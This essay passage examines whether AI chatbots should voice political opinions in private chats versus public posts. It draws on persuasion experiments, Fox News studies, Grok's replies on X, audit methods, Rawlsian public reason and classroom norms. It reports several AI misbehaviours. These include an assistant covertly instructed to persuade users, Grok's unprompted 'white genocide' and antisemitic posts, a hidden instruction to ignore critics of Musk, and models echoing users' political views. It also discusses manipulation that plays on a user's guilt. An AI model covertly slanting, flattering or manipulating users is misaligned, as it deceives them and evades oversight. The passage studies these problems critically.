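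In an earlier trial on the same platform, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant instructed either to stress the benefits of social media for mental health or to cover benefits and harms equally. The one-sided version moved attitudes 0.17 standard deviations further in favour of social media. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and had almost disappeared nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions. A chatbot's slant can therefore measurably change attitudes when people do discuss the subject, even if they did not come for a debate.

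Participants noticed some of the hidden persuasion about UBI. Compared with people whose assistant had not been instructed to persuade them, they rated their assistant 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them and 0.12 higher on bias. They were also 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. Despite these early signs of distrust, their stated trust did not fall, they sent about as many messages as other participants, and the experiment found no loss of users.

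The study may overstate or understate the effect of AI persuasion in ordinary use. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. They would expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. But they also kept the instruction restrained to avoid suspicion and did not train the models to persuade, so a company that used stronger instructions or persuasion training might have a larger effect. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which could have made them more guarded than ordinary users.

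The 0.034 figure also doesn't measure the shift in the whole group's average opinion, because the assistant argued for UBI with opponents and against it with supporters, so the two movements partly cancelled out. A company with its own preference would push everyone the same way. The effect was larger on opponents (0.057 standard deviations) than on supporters (0.022), partly because arguments for UBI were easier to fit into conversation. The study did not test how much an assistant could strengthen views people already held.

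### How often people discuss politics with an assistant

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on 250,000 American conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in late September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. A radio station can bring up the election with all its listeners in every bulletin, whereas Claude mostly discusses it only when users raise it.

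The share rose sharply as the vote approached. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations on Election Day touched on politics, and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. If the two analyses used the same definitions, the election share grew about tenfold in under six weeks. The timing matters because influence so close to a vote has little time to fade.

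Most people wanted information, such as where candidates stood on an issue. Users wanted help with comparing the options or making a choice far more often when the contest was less prominent, as with ballot measures and elections for judges. Those voters may have heard little from anyone else, so a consistent lean in Claude's answers could have more effect on them than on people choosing a president.

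The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude for strategic advice on a mayoral primary because she wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city councillor. The voter had chosen the goal, so the advice did not simply reflect Claude's own political preference. But if other voters with the same goal got the same advice, it could have moved votes from Raman to Bass.

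Anthropic's percentages count conversations rather than people, so the share of users who ever ask about politics could be much higher than the share of conversations about politics. Someone who uses Claude for programming all day and asks one question about a ballot measure adds many conversations to the total but only one to the political count, yet that one answer may decide how they vote.

A small percentage of a large total can still be a large number. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* ranks politics and public record 66th among 189 topics, just behind photo editing. Its author, who once advised Facebook, recalls that the company's executives used to point out that politics made up only about 6% of what users saw. Many people still believed that a technology with billions of users could shape elections through that small share of its activity. If 0.51% of an assistant's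 100 million weekly conversations were about elections, that would be 510,000 conversations a week.

People can encounter a model's political views without asking about politics. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. A slant on taxes or wages could therefore appear in many more conversations than a slant on abortion. An opinion norm that applied only to questions about candidates would not cover most of those conversations.

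### What slanted television and advertising did

Research on television and advertising shows the effects of openly slanted sources outside the laboratory. The Fox News Channel, which was well to the right of the other main television news sources, started in October 1996. Cable companies in neighbouring towns added it in different years, largely for reasons unrelated to local politics. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used this natural experiment to study the presidential vote in 9,256 towns.

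Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had gained Fox News than in comparable towns that had not. The two groups had shown no such difference between 1988 and 1996, before the channel could have influenced them. This makes it less likely that Fox News had arrived in places that were already becoming more Republican.

Only about 35% of American households could receive Fox News in 2000, so the estimated national effect was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan think this was likely decisive in that year's very close presidential election.

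The effect on actual viewers was much larger, because most people who could receive the channel did not watch it. If the audience includes everyone who recalled watching in the past week, Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. The figure is 11% to 28% if the audience includes only people who recorded at least a full half-hour in a week-long diary. A chatbot might likewise have a large effect on its users but a small one on the country.

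Fox News also raised the Republican vote in Senate races by 0.7 percentage points, although it did not cover the candidates in most of them. DellaVigna and Kaplan take this as evidence of a general ideological shift. An assistant's lean might spread similarly, with its answers about taxes affecting users' views on subjects they never asked about. The effect of Fox News was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which fits the idea that competition limits a slanted source's influence.

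*Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) estimates Fox News's effect on voting using the channel's position in local cable line-ups, which affects how much people watch. Among viewers who watched 2.5 more minutes a week because of the channel's position, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 points. The researchers then modelled how people choose channels and how watching them changes their views. According to The Emory Wheel, a student newspaper, they estimated from this model that Fox News added 0.46 points to the Republican vote in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The later figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that the effect of a steady lean can add up over several elections.

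Single advertisements do much less. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign in 59 experiments with about 34,000 people. *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) reports that the effects were small but detectable. Velez and colleagues describe the effect of their eight weeks of hidden persuasion as comparable to the effect of such advertisements on a candidate's popularity. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured actual votes in a field experiment and found that advertisements with more than 1.1 million impressions had only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

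A chatbot could resemble either kind of source. A person who asks about the wealth tax once and forgets the answer is like someone who has seen one advertisement, while a person who gets most of their news and advice from the same assistant for years is more like a regular viewer of one channel. The eight-week experiment is the better guide to the effect of occasional mentions of one policy, but it can't show what years of exposure to a political lean across many issues would do.

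### Do small effects wash out?

One objection to this concern is that small effects disappear before they matter. Coppock and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effects of political messages faded quickly, and the AI's advantage in the contest with human persuaders also mostly faded within months. Rival campaigns answer one another, so their effects partly cancel. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, whose attitudes are hardest to change.

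A small effect can still decide a close election. Both Coppock and Velez's team make this point about their own results, and the Fox News estimate for 2000 gives it some historical support. Suppose a third of voters used one assistant and it moved their votes by 1 percentage point in the same direction. The national shift would be about 0.33 points, more than the estimated effect of Fox News in 2000. The experiment on UBI neither establishes nor rules out that an assistant could do this in a presidential race.

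Influence also has less time to fade when people consult an assistant on the day they vote, as many Claude users did in November 2026. A campaign that buys advertisements can expect its rival to buy some too, but nobody ensures that people who get a slanted answer from a model also see an opposing one.

The reply about close elections is too broad on its own. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Yurukoglu said that in a close election "anything could flip an election." A newspaper's endorsement or a candidate's last advertisement could also do so, and few people would forbid either. The stronger concern is that one developer's choices could push voters in the same direction in every close contest at once, through answers that most users do not see as campaigning.

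If a popular model gives everyone who asks the same opinion on the wealth tax, labelled as opinion, the label may help each user judge it, but the model still pushes them all in the same direction. Advocacy on request can shift the average view less, because some users ask for the case in favour and others for the case against, but only if the model argues both sides equally well.

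## Whether others can see and answer what the AI said

If a radio bulletin gives the wrong figure for how much a wealth tax would raise, an opponent or a rival journalist can publish the correct one, or replay the recording the next time the station covers the subject. In a private chat, only the user sees the mistake, so nobody else can correct it. This is the case for treating publicity as a safeguard and holding private chat to the stricter opinion norm.

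### What an audience can do

Other people can protect a listener by rebutting a bad answer, as an economist might do under a public post about the tax. They can quote the AI's earlier statements when it contradicts itself. They can also compare what it tells different people, which may expose a slant that no single answer reveals. The prospect of exposure may make a developer more careful, since it has a reputation to protect.

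American free-speech law has long relied on rebuttal. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the remedy for falsehood is "more speech, not enforced silence", as long as there is time for discussion to expose it. A private chat with an AI may leave plenty of time, but nobody else is there to answer what the AI says.

Even in an open forum, rebuttal can help only if someone who knows better sees the AI's statement and takes the trouble to answer it, and the people it misled see the answer.

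### When everyone knows what everyone heard

Publicity can also make a statement more powerful. Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains why through **common knowledge**. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

Suppose Anna and Ben belong to a party whose leaders oppose a wealth tax. Both privately favour it, but each would say so at a meeting only if the other would too. In separate chats, a chatbot tells each of them that most members favour the tax. Anna still doesn't know whether Ben has heard this, so she may keep quiet. If the chatbot instead posts the same sentence in the party's online group, where Anna and Ben can each see that the other has read it, both have more reason to speak up.

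Chwe's evidence includes television advertising. Companies selling products that are more attractive when other people use them, such as computers, tended to pay more per viewer to advertise on popular programmes, where viewers know that many others are watching. Eric Arias published a more direct test in 2019. In a town in southern Mexico, some residents privately heard a radio drama opposing violence against women, while others heard it in ways that let them know their neighbours had heard it too. Arias found that the drama affected attitudes and perceived norms only when the listening was public.

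The Mexican drama concerned behaviour that depends heavily on what neighbours will tolerate, so the result may not apply to tax policy. But it suggests that an AI opinion in a national bulletin could make opponents of a tax feel unusual, and therefore less likely to speak up, without persuading them. Private answers could have a weaker version of this effect if users assumed that everyone got the same answer.

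On this argument, broadcast needs the stricter norm. A rebuttal can become common knowledge too, but only if it reaches the same audience. Both arguments therefore depend on how many people see a public statement and what they see afterwards. Grok's public replies on X are a good test.

### How many people see Grok's replies

Bobek and colleagues collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, of which 38.0% touched on politics. The median reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Nearly 80% of the requests came inside existing threads, typically about five hours after the thread began, when many readers had probably moved on. The researchers suggest that Grok may function "more as a private resource" than as a public intervention.

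Later in 2025 the typical audience was even smaller. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) covers 41,735 English-language interactions from August to November. After 48 hours, the median reply had 20 views, while the median post that started a conversation had 39,304.

A few replies had much larger audiences than the median of 20 views, which raised the mean to 147. Replies in the less-viewed half received at most 20 views each, so they contributed at most 10 views to the mean. The other half therefore received at least 93% of all views. Grok posted about 8,500 English replies an hour, or 204,000 a day. At 147 views each, a day's replies would collect about 30 million views.

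Neither study reports separately on what the most viewed replies said or how often they were wrong, though both publicity arguments matter most for those replies. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes how wrong AI fact-checks of photographs posted by Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, fed hours of public debate before Grok corrected itself. People challenged the answer, but many readers could have stopped following the argument before the correction.

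In the sample that Mei's team studied, 56.9% of the AI's replies received no response. Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, compared Grok's posts with human posts in the same conversations, leaving out the post that started each one, and found that Grok's received 37.5% fewer replies. Their sample probably contains more popular threads than Mei's, since Grok's posts averaged 38.8 likes, compared with 0.78 in Mei's.

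X also has a formal rebuttal system called Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts. X displays a note once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify early that year. Of these, 84.4% had no note of any kind, and only 3.3% had a note that X displayed. The displayed notes appeared a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which usually answered in about a minute.

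These notes concern the posts that users asked Grok about, not Grok's answers. Those answers are replies, which volunteers rarely annotate. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only one of 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check. This system is therefore unlikely to visibly correct an error by Grok.

Grok may also be weakening Community Notes. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found fewer note requests, contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch than projected from the previous three months. Other changes during that time could explain part of the difference. If people do replace notes with questions to Grok, more of X's fact-checking will come from one source, and fewer people will have practice contradicting it.

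### Asking Grok to settle an argument

A public reply may matter in the argument where it appears even if few people read it. Migliarini and colleagues found that users often ask Grok to referee political disputes, on subjects from Nigerian elections to vaccine safety. When one user asked it to choose between three Nigerian politicians on competence, capacity and credibility, Grok gave Peter Obi a "narrow edge". Another user then wrote that anyone who could not "appreciate this" was an enemy of the nation. The researchers argue that such answers carry "implicit authority" because users see the model as neutral.

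Users asked Grok for fact-checks in 21.7% of the interactions that Mei's team studied, and for help in supporting their own argument in 18.9%, with some overlap. Some quoted its earlier posts as evidence instead of asking again. Being able to quote an AI should help critics hold it to account, but it can also lead people to treat an answer given to one person as an authority for everyone else. An AI that gives its view in a public dispute is addressing both the person who asked and the opponent against whom that person will use the answer.

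Opponents sometimes reply to Grok, and Mei's team classified 13.5% of the interactions as debates with it. Grok often stood by its answer, but it apologised and changed its view when it recognised a mistake, such as relying on a biased source. But answers are harder to rebut when they don't identify their evidence. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source, while another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

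Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and a similar account run by Perplexity in *@Grok Is This True?* In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings agreed with those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. According to Wack and Warren, a revised version from September 2026 reports a smaller gap, with 57.9% agreement for Grok on 188 posts and 59.3% among the fact-checkers.

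In the newer figures, Grok comes close to the professionals, but the professionals often disagree with each other about the posts that users query. A one-word verdict on such a post, from anyone, would give readers false certainty. An AI answering in public would do better to say which part of a claim is settled and which part people still dispute.

Not everyone may come to treat Grok's verdicts as an official view. Renault and colleagues showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and found that they improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do. But when participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses differed by party. On X, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were more likely to be Republicans, and those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated,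 and on 13.6% one called the claim true and the other false. Readers who see conflicting verdicts in a thread learn that AI systems can disagree, which they would not learn from a private chat with one of them.

Public AI answers may also make it easier for people to correct one another. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that used Grok. Within a day, 36 of the corrections people wrote themselves had drawn a personal attack, compared with none of those that used Grok. The study was small, and people may call on Grok in calmer arguments, so the difference could have other causes. If Grok does reduce hostility, banning it from public disputes would remove a useful source of rebuttal as well as a possible source of bias.

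### The "white genocide" replies

Grok's unprompted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa began on 14 May 2025. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck tested Grok with a photograph from a dog show and the question "is this true?" According to Newsday (2025), the reply called the claim of white genocide "highly controversial" and described evidence some people cite for it.

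The replies were slanted mainly in their choice of subject, which Grok's owner, Elon Musk, often raised on X. Their wording might seem balanced on its own. A rule against stating opinions would not have stopped the replies, because they attributed the claim to other people.

Users noticed within hours because they could see the same subject under unrelated posts. After a backlash, the Grok account began deleting the replies, SpaceDaily reports, and by Thursday they appeared to have stopped. Late that day, nearly two days after the change, the developer xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification" of Grok's instructions. The company promised to publish the instructions and have staff monitor Grok around the clock.

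### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread hate online. The weekend before, xAI had told it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. xAI had also told it that such claims should be well substantiated.

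xAI later gave a further explanation. In a statement quoted by The Post Millennial (2025), it said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* adds that these made Grok susceptible to existing posts by X users, including extremist ones. The public setting therefore helped to cause the fault as well as expose it. A model in a private chat would not normally have strangers' posts in front of it.

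The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, condemned the posts on X, according to Ynetnews' *Musk chatbot Grok removes antisemitic posts after backlash*. ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) reports that X deleted some of them several hours after they appeared. xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction the same day, Tuesday 8 July, and apologised that Saturday. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the faulty code had run for 16 hours.

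Publicity brought a quick response in both cases, but not good corrections. Deleting a reply does nothing for people who have already read it, and it removes evidence that outsiders could use to measure the problem. The July deletion was also incomplete, as The Decoder found some of the posts still accessible. X could have attached a correction to each faulty reply and notified the person who had asked.

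### Would anyone have noticed in private?

Both faults affected the version of Grok that replies on X, so neither episode shows directly what would have happened in private chats. When the company froze Grok's public account in July, people could still talk with Grok privately.

The May fault would probably have become public in any setting, because some people who asked about baseball and read about South African farmers would have posted screenshots. An earlier fault became public in a similar way in February 2025. Users of Grok's private chat saw in its displayed reasoning an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and they published what they found.

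If Grok had given its South Africa answer only in private chats, it might have taken longer to work out the cause. Golbeck concluded that somebody had written the answer into the system because Grok's replies kept making nearly identical points, when a chatbot's answers usually vary. She could compare replies to many people, but a private user who saw only one strange answer might have dismissed it as a glitch.

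The July fault would have been easier to miss in private chat, where a user who invites an antisemitic answer and likes it has no reason to report it. On X, most of the people who objected to the answers had not asked the questions. This is a strong reason for more caution in private chat, because the user is best placed to notice a slanted answer but may be pleased with it.

A subtle slant would be hard to detect in either setting. If a developer instructed a model to include one extra argument against the wealth tax in each answer, no single reply would look strange. Participants in the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion only slightly raised their ratings of the assistant's bias. Tech Policy Press quotes the journalist Heather Bryant, who asked why anyone who had seen Grok manipulated would assume that other chatbots were not "similarly but less obviously compromised".

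Researchers can check an AI's public replies for slant because the replies leave a record. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok's answers were often inaccurate and contradicted one another. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) draws on a year of Grok's replies that mention Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. The record has gaps, since about 15% of the replies in the sample from late 2025 became unavailable within 48 hours, mostly because users deleted their questions. Outsiders have no comparable record of private chats, and publishing one would expose the users.

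### Checking private chats from outside

Outsiders can still question the same chatbot themselves. In an audit, researchers write a set of prompts, put them to one or more models and score the answers. They can ask about a wealth tax as often as they like, and then ask the same question with the sides reversed, whereas people who monitor radio have to wait for a station to discuss the subject.

In June 2025, NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight data showed China sending military aid to Iran, and it reports that six repeated this false claim as fact. Grok's and Perplexity's public accounts on X made the same mistake, so the error found in private testing also appeared in public. In a broader audit, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) put 100 claims on five misinformation-prone topics to four assistants and checked the sources they cited.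 GPT-4o cited unreliable sources more often on sensitive topics. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated.

These audits mostly concern claims that evidence can settle. To find a lean on a contested question, researchers have to repeat each prompt many times, because the answers vary. Suppose a model's answers favour the wealth tax with probability *p* and oppose it otherwise. In *n* independent answers, the share in favour has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is the typical size of the chance error. If *p* is 55%, the standard error with 100 answers is about 5 percentage points, as large as the lean, so the auditor could easily mistake the lean for chance. With 1,600 answers it is about 1.2 points, and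 the lean would be clear, but only for that wording of the question.

An audit may also test a different product from the one people use. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact could not tell which versions of the chatbots people had in their apps, so it tested models through the companies' developer interfaces. When Full Fact contacted Google about Gemini's errors, Google said the Gemini website had consistently debunked the same claims. A monthly audit would probably also miss a 16-hour fault that users on X noticed the same day.

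Auditing is even harder when an assistant remembers what users have told it, as many now do, because auditors usually start with an empty account. Suppose an assistant knows that one user owns a farm and another runs a food bank. If both ask about the wealth tax, it might tell the farmer about forced sales of land and the food bank manager about money for school meals. Both answers could be accurate and relevant, yet each person would get only the side they already favoured. An auditor using an empty account might get both arguments and conclude that the model was balanced.

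Auditors can invent users with different histories, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 possible profiles, and testing each one 1,600 times would take more than 1.6 million answers to a single question. Auditors could test a random sample of profiles instead, although a short invented history is a poor substitute for years of real conversation. Volunteers could donate their chats, but they may differ from other users. Developers hold the real conversations and can analyse them in bulk, as Anthropic did before the 2026 midterms, but outsiders have to trust the company's choice of what to measure and publish.

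None of these methods puts an opponent in the conversation when the user reads the answer. An assistant could partly make up for this by offering to answer the same question again without using the user's history. The farmer could then compare the two answers to see which arguments the assistant had left out, which no outside auditor has the information to do.

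## Who asked, and in what role the AI answers

A farmer who asks an assistant about a wealth tax has chosen the subject, and can question the answer or close the app. A driver listening to the radio hears about the tax because an editor put it in the bulletin. Some people think this difference justifies a looser opinion norm for chat, because someone who asks for an opinion has consented to hear it and the AI isn't imposing it on them.

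When someone asks for an AI's opinion, their consent addresses the complaint that the AI is forcing its views on people. It doesn't make those views fair or accurate or reduce correlated influence, and it covers only what the person asked about.

### What asking permits

Suppose a user asks whether wages have kept up with prices, and the AI gives the figures, then adds that the government should raise welfare benefits. The user started this private exchange but did not ask for an opinion on welfare, just as radio listeners do not ask for an opinion they hear in a bulletin.

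*Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* (McAvoy, 2023) calls such slips "political seepage". The term comes from *The Political Classroom* (2015), a study of American high schools by Diana Hess and McAvoy. In one example, an economics teacher says during a lecture that all the indicators show the economy improved under President Obama, and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know the subject. Most major indicators had improved since the recession, but wages for the lowest-paid 40% of workers had stayed flat, so the claim depends on which indicators one compares.

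McAvoy objects that this teacher imposes a view, because the students get no evidence and no invitation to disagree. Hess and McAvoy found that students in the same class often disagreed about whether a teacher had shared a political opinion. Other research suggests that teachers usually don't remember their own slips. A chatbot's user may likewise miss the remark about welfare and so never question it.

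Some models have expressed opinions before anyone asked for them, then usually declined to give one when asked. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users mentioned their views in small talk, then asked one of six AI systems for its own. On abortion, DeepSeek and Mistral took no position in about three-quarters of their answers to the direct question, but their earlier replies to the small talk had leaned towards the user's view. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), DeepSeek's reply to the user's last statement averaged 2.92 with strong conservatives and 6.91 with strong liberals.

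Broadcast audiences sometimes ask for opinions too. A viewer who picks a programme because its presenter argues for lower taxes has requested opinions about as clearly as a chat user has. If an AI presented the programme and the channel announced its leaning, viewers' consent would be a reason to let it argue. However, the viewer has not chosen every topic, and someone who leaves the television on after the news has not chosen the presenter or the topics.

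Deciding what an AI should say is harder when bystanders will read its reply. When someone replies to a politician's post by asking Grok about the tax, the others in the thread have agreed to read an argument among people, not an AI's verdict on it. The AI could post the evidence in the thread and offer its opinion in a private chat, but that would hide the opinion from the people best placed to rebut it.

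### When a campaign starts the conversation

A private conversation can also begin without a request. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain how they would view such a conversation. Participants named an issue they cared about, then read about outreach from a campaign that disagreed with them on it. The researchers varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade, and whether the conversation would be with a person or an AI chatbot. The table shows how each change affected average ratings on seven-point scales.

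| Rating | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a person (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptability of the outreach** | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| **Perceived threat to freedom** | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| **Negative view of the organisation** | +0.38 / +0.40 | +0.55 / +0.48 |

People seem to dislike persuasion mainly because it puts pressure on their opinions, and AI mainly because they see it as an unsuitable messenger. They rated the chatbot lower even when it was only going to inform them. Combining AI with persuasion did not provoke the especially bad reaction the researchers had expected. In Britain, the combination was less harmful on four of the six measures than one would predict from the two separate effects. Using AI had no detectable effect on people's willingness to take part, so their disapproval may not stop them from participating.

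Participants judged a description rather than talking with a chatbot, but other polls show similar wariness. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* found that 73.7% of respondents want campaigns always to disclose that AI wrote a message, while 3.5% think campaigns should not have to. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57% of American voters had little or no trust in AI to give accurate and unbiased information. These attitudes support a strict norm for an AI that approaches people uninvited, even one at a time, but they are weaker evidence for such a norm when a user asks an assistant for its opinion.

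### Whom the AI speaks for

A campaign's chatbot differs from a general assistant partly because it speaks for a candidate. The philosopher John Rawls made such roles central to the theory of **public reason**. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes this as the requirement that the rules of common life be justifiable to everyone they are meant to bind.

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, holds that on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, officials should give reasons that others, as free and equal citizens, could reasonably accept. A finance minister could defend a wealth tax as a way to give poor children a fairer start, but should not rest the case on scripture alone. Public reason differs from reticence because it limits the grounds officials offer but still lets them state and argue for their conclusions.

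Rawls's idea of public reason binds only people in what he calls the public political forum: judges, other government officials, and candidates and their campaign managers. It does not bind the "background culture" of churches, universities and other associations, or "media of any kind". The limit depends on the speaker's role rather than the size of the audience, so it applies to a judge whose ruling hardly anyone reads but not to a newspaper with a million readers.

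Rawls holds candidates and their managers responsible for what others say on the candidate's behalf. A campaign's chatbot would therefore fall within his public political forum, even when it talks to one voter in private. A tax authority's chatbot would also fall within it if it defended the government's policy. A general assistant speaks for neither a candidate nor a government, which seems to put it in what Rawls calls the background culture. Fisher and colleagues add that private companies have free-speech rights, which encourage them to contribute to public discussion.

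One objection is that a single assistant may answer questions for members of all the diverse associations that make up what Rawls calls the background culture. People may also treat its answers as rulings, as some users of X treat Grok's. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that legitimacy falters when private actors exercise public-facing authority without authorisation. A dominant assistant comes uncomfortably close to doing this.

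But Rawls's limit exists because political power is coercive, and an assistant cannot make or enforce a law. Applying the limit to every chat would also stop an assistant from helping a Catholic work out what the Church's teaching implies about a wealth tax, since that requires reasoning from religious premises.

Another objection is that an AI should not be one of the speakers at all. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that language models should serve only as tools in democratic discussion. They could translate, summarise, or point out considerations someone had missed, while people kept authority over what counts as a good reason. That would rule out an AI that argued for its own view, but not one that helped a person write a speech. In an earlier passage quoted in First Things' *Tyranny of Public Reason*, Rawls also applied public reason to ordinary citizens engaged in political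 advocacy in the public forum. On that view, the person who delivered the speech would be responsible for its reasons, whoever drafted it.

A general assistant seems to fit better in the background culture. That removes one reason for restricting its opinions, but people there often accept stricter norms because of their jobs.

### Professionals who keep their views to themselves

Many professionals avoid discussing politics with the people they serve, even in private. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model to behave, asks Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions, as "most professionals interacting with the public do".

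Some professionals keep their opinions to themselves even when asked. In another of McAvoy's examples, a class has spent two weeks studying gun law and is divided over a ban on assault rifles. A student asks the teacher, Mr. Ford, what he thinks. He opposes the ban but replies that the students must decide, and asks someone from each side to give the best argument for the view they reject.

McAvoy's first reason for caution is the teacher's authority, since pupils who know little about politics may assume a view is correct because a teacher holds it. Second, attendance is mostly compulsory, and a state should not make children attend school and then use it to win support for a party. Third, education should develop autonomy, meaning the ability to weigh evidence and reconsider one's own commitments. All three would apply to a teacher with one pupil, though a class of 20 to 40 makes the decision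 harder because the pupils have competing needs.

Hess and McAvoy distinguish sharing a view (presenting it as one among many) from advocating it (trying to convince the class), and they do not conclude that teachers must always keep their views to themselves. Of the 518 students they surveyed, 79% thought it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions. In interviews, students who favoured sharing felt strongly that teachers should not push those opinions. About half of the 35 teachers surveyed worried about influencing students, but according to West Side Story's *Freedom of teach*, most students did not change their beliefs after hearing a teacher's view.

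McAvoy thinks Mr. Ford could justifiably have answered, because the students had already worked through the competing arguments. An assistant might likewise give a labelled opinion on the wealth tax to someone who has spent an hour examining it, and hold back with someone who has just heard of it. It could also follow the example of Mr. Kushner, a teacher whom RealClearEducation's *The Case for the Political Classroom* (2021) presents as a model of good practice. He keeps his views private and acts as a facilitator. Teachers in that role supply missing information, ask probing questions and often play devil's advocate. A chatbot can do all of this with a user, but a news presenter can't question viewers.

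In one of McAvoy's examples, the number of speakers matters. A teacher wears a Hillary Clinton badge to school. Students will see it as one person's opinion if other teachers wear different badges, but if every teacher wears the same one, the school appears to have taken a side and other views get crowded out. A widely used assistant is more like the school where every teacher wears the same badge, because all its users hear from the same model.

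Doctors and reference librarians usually help one person at a time. A patient who asks a doctor about a wealth tax has agreed to hear an answer, but depends on that doctor for treatment and may be reluctant to argue. The patient may also give the opinion more weight than it deserves because the doctor is an expert in medicine. A librarian has less power over a reader, but the reader relies on the librarian to find good books on both sides, and may doubt the selection after learning which side the librarian favours.

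An assistant can acquire unearned authority just as the doctor can. If it has just completed someone's tax return correctly, its view on whether the tax is fair may sound expert too. Anthropic accepts that people may come to rely on AI as they do on "a good doctor, an encyclopedia, or a domain expert", provided their trust depends on how reliable the AI is. Users can check an assistant's reliability at arithmetic, but they have no comparable way to test a value judgement. They can usually leave more easily than a pupil or a patient, so the case for reticence is strongest where leaving is harder, as it is for people who depend on one assistant for advice about their health, money and work.

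### Explaining to a person or working on them

Trusted advisers also learn a great deal about the people they advise, and they could use it to tailor their arguments. Tailoring has added little persuasive power in experiments, but trying to exploit someone can be wrong even if it fails.

An AI might explain a wealth tax to a farmer using an example about land and to a shopkeeper using one about inventory. If both learn the same facts, including those that count against the AI's own view, the tailoring helps them judge for themselves. But if the AI knows the farmer feels guilty about an inheritance and brings up that guilt to win support for the tax, it has chosen an argument that exploits the farmer's weak point, with little regard for whether it bears on the merits of the tax.

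Many cases fall between these two, such as when the AI picks a true and relevant argument because it is the one most likely to persuade this listener. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that Claude should suspect manipulation if it would not be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or if it expects they would be upset to find out. An AI could readily tell the farmer that it mentioned land because the farmer owns land, but not that it was playing on the farmer's guilt. The rule is less helpful with omissions, because leaving out an unwelcome fact can look like ordinary tact.

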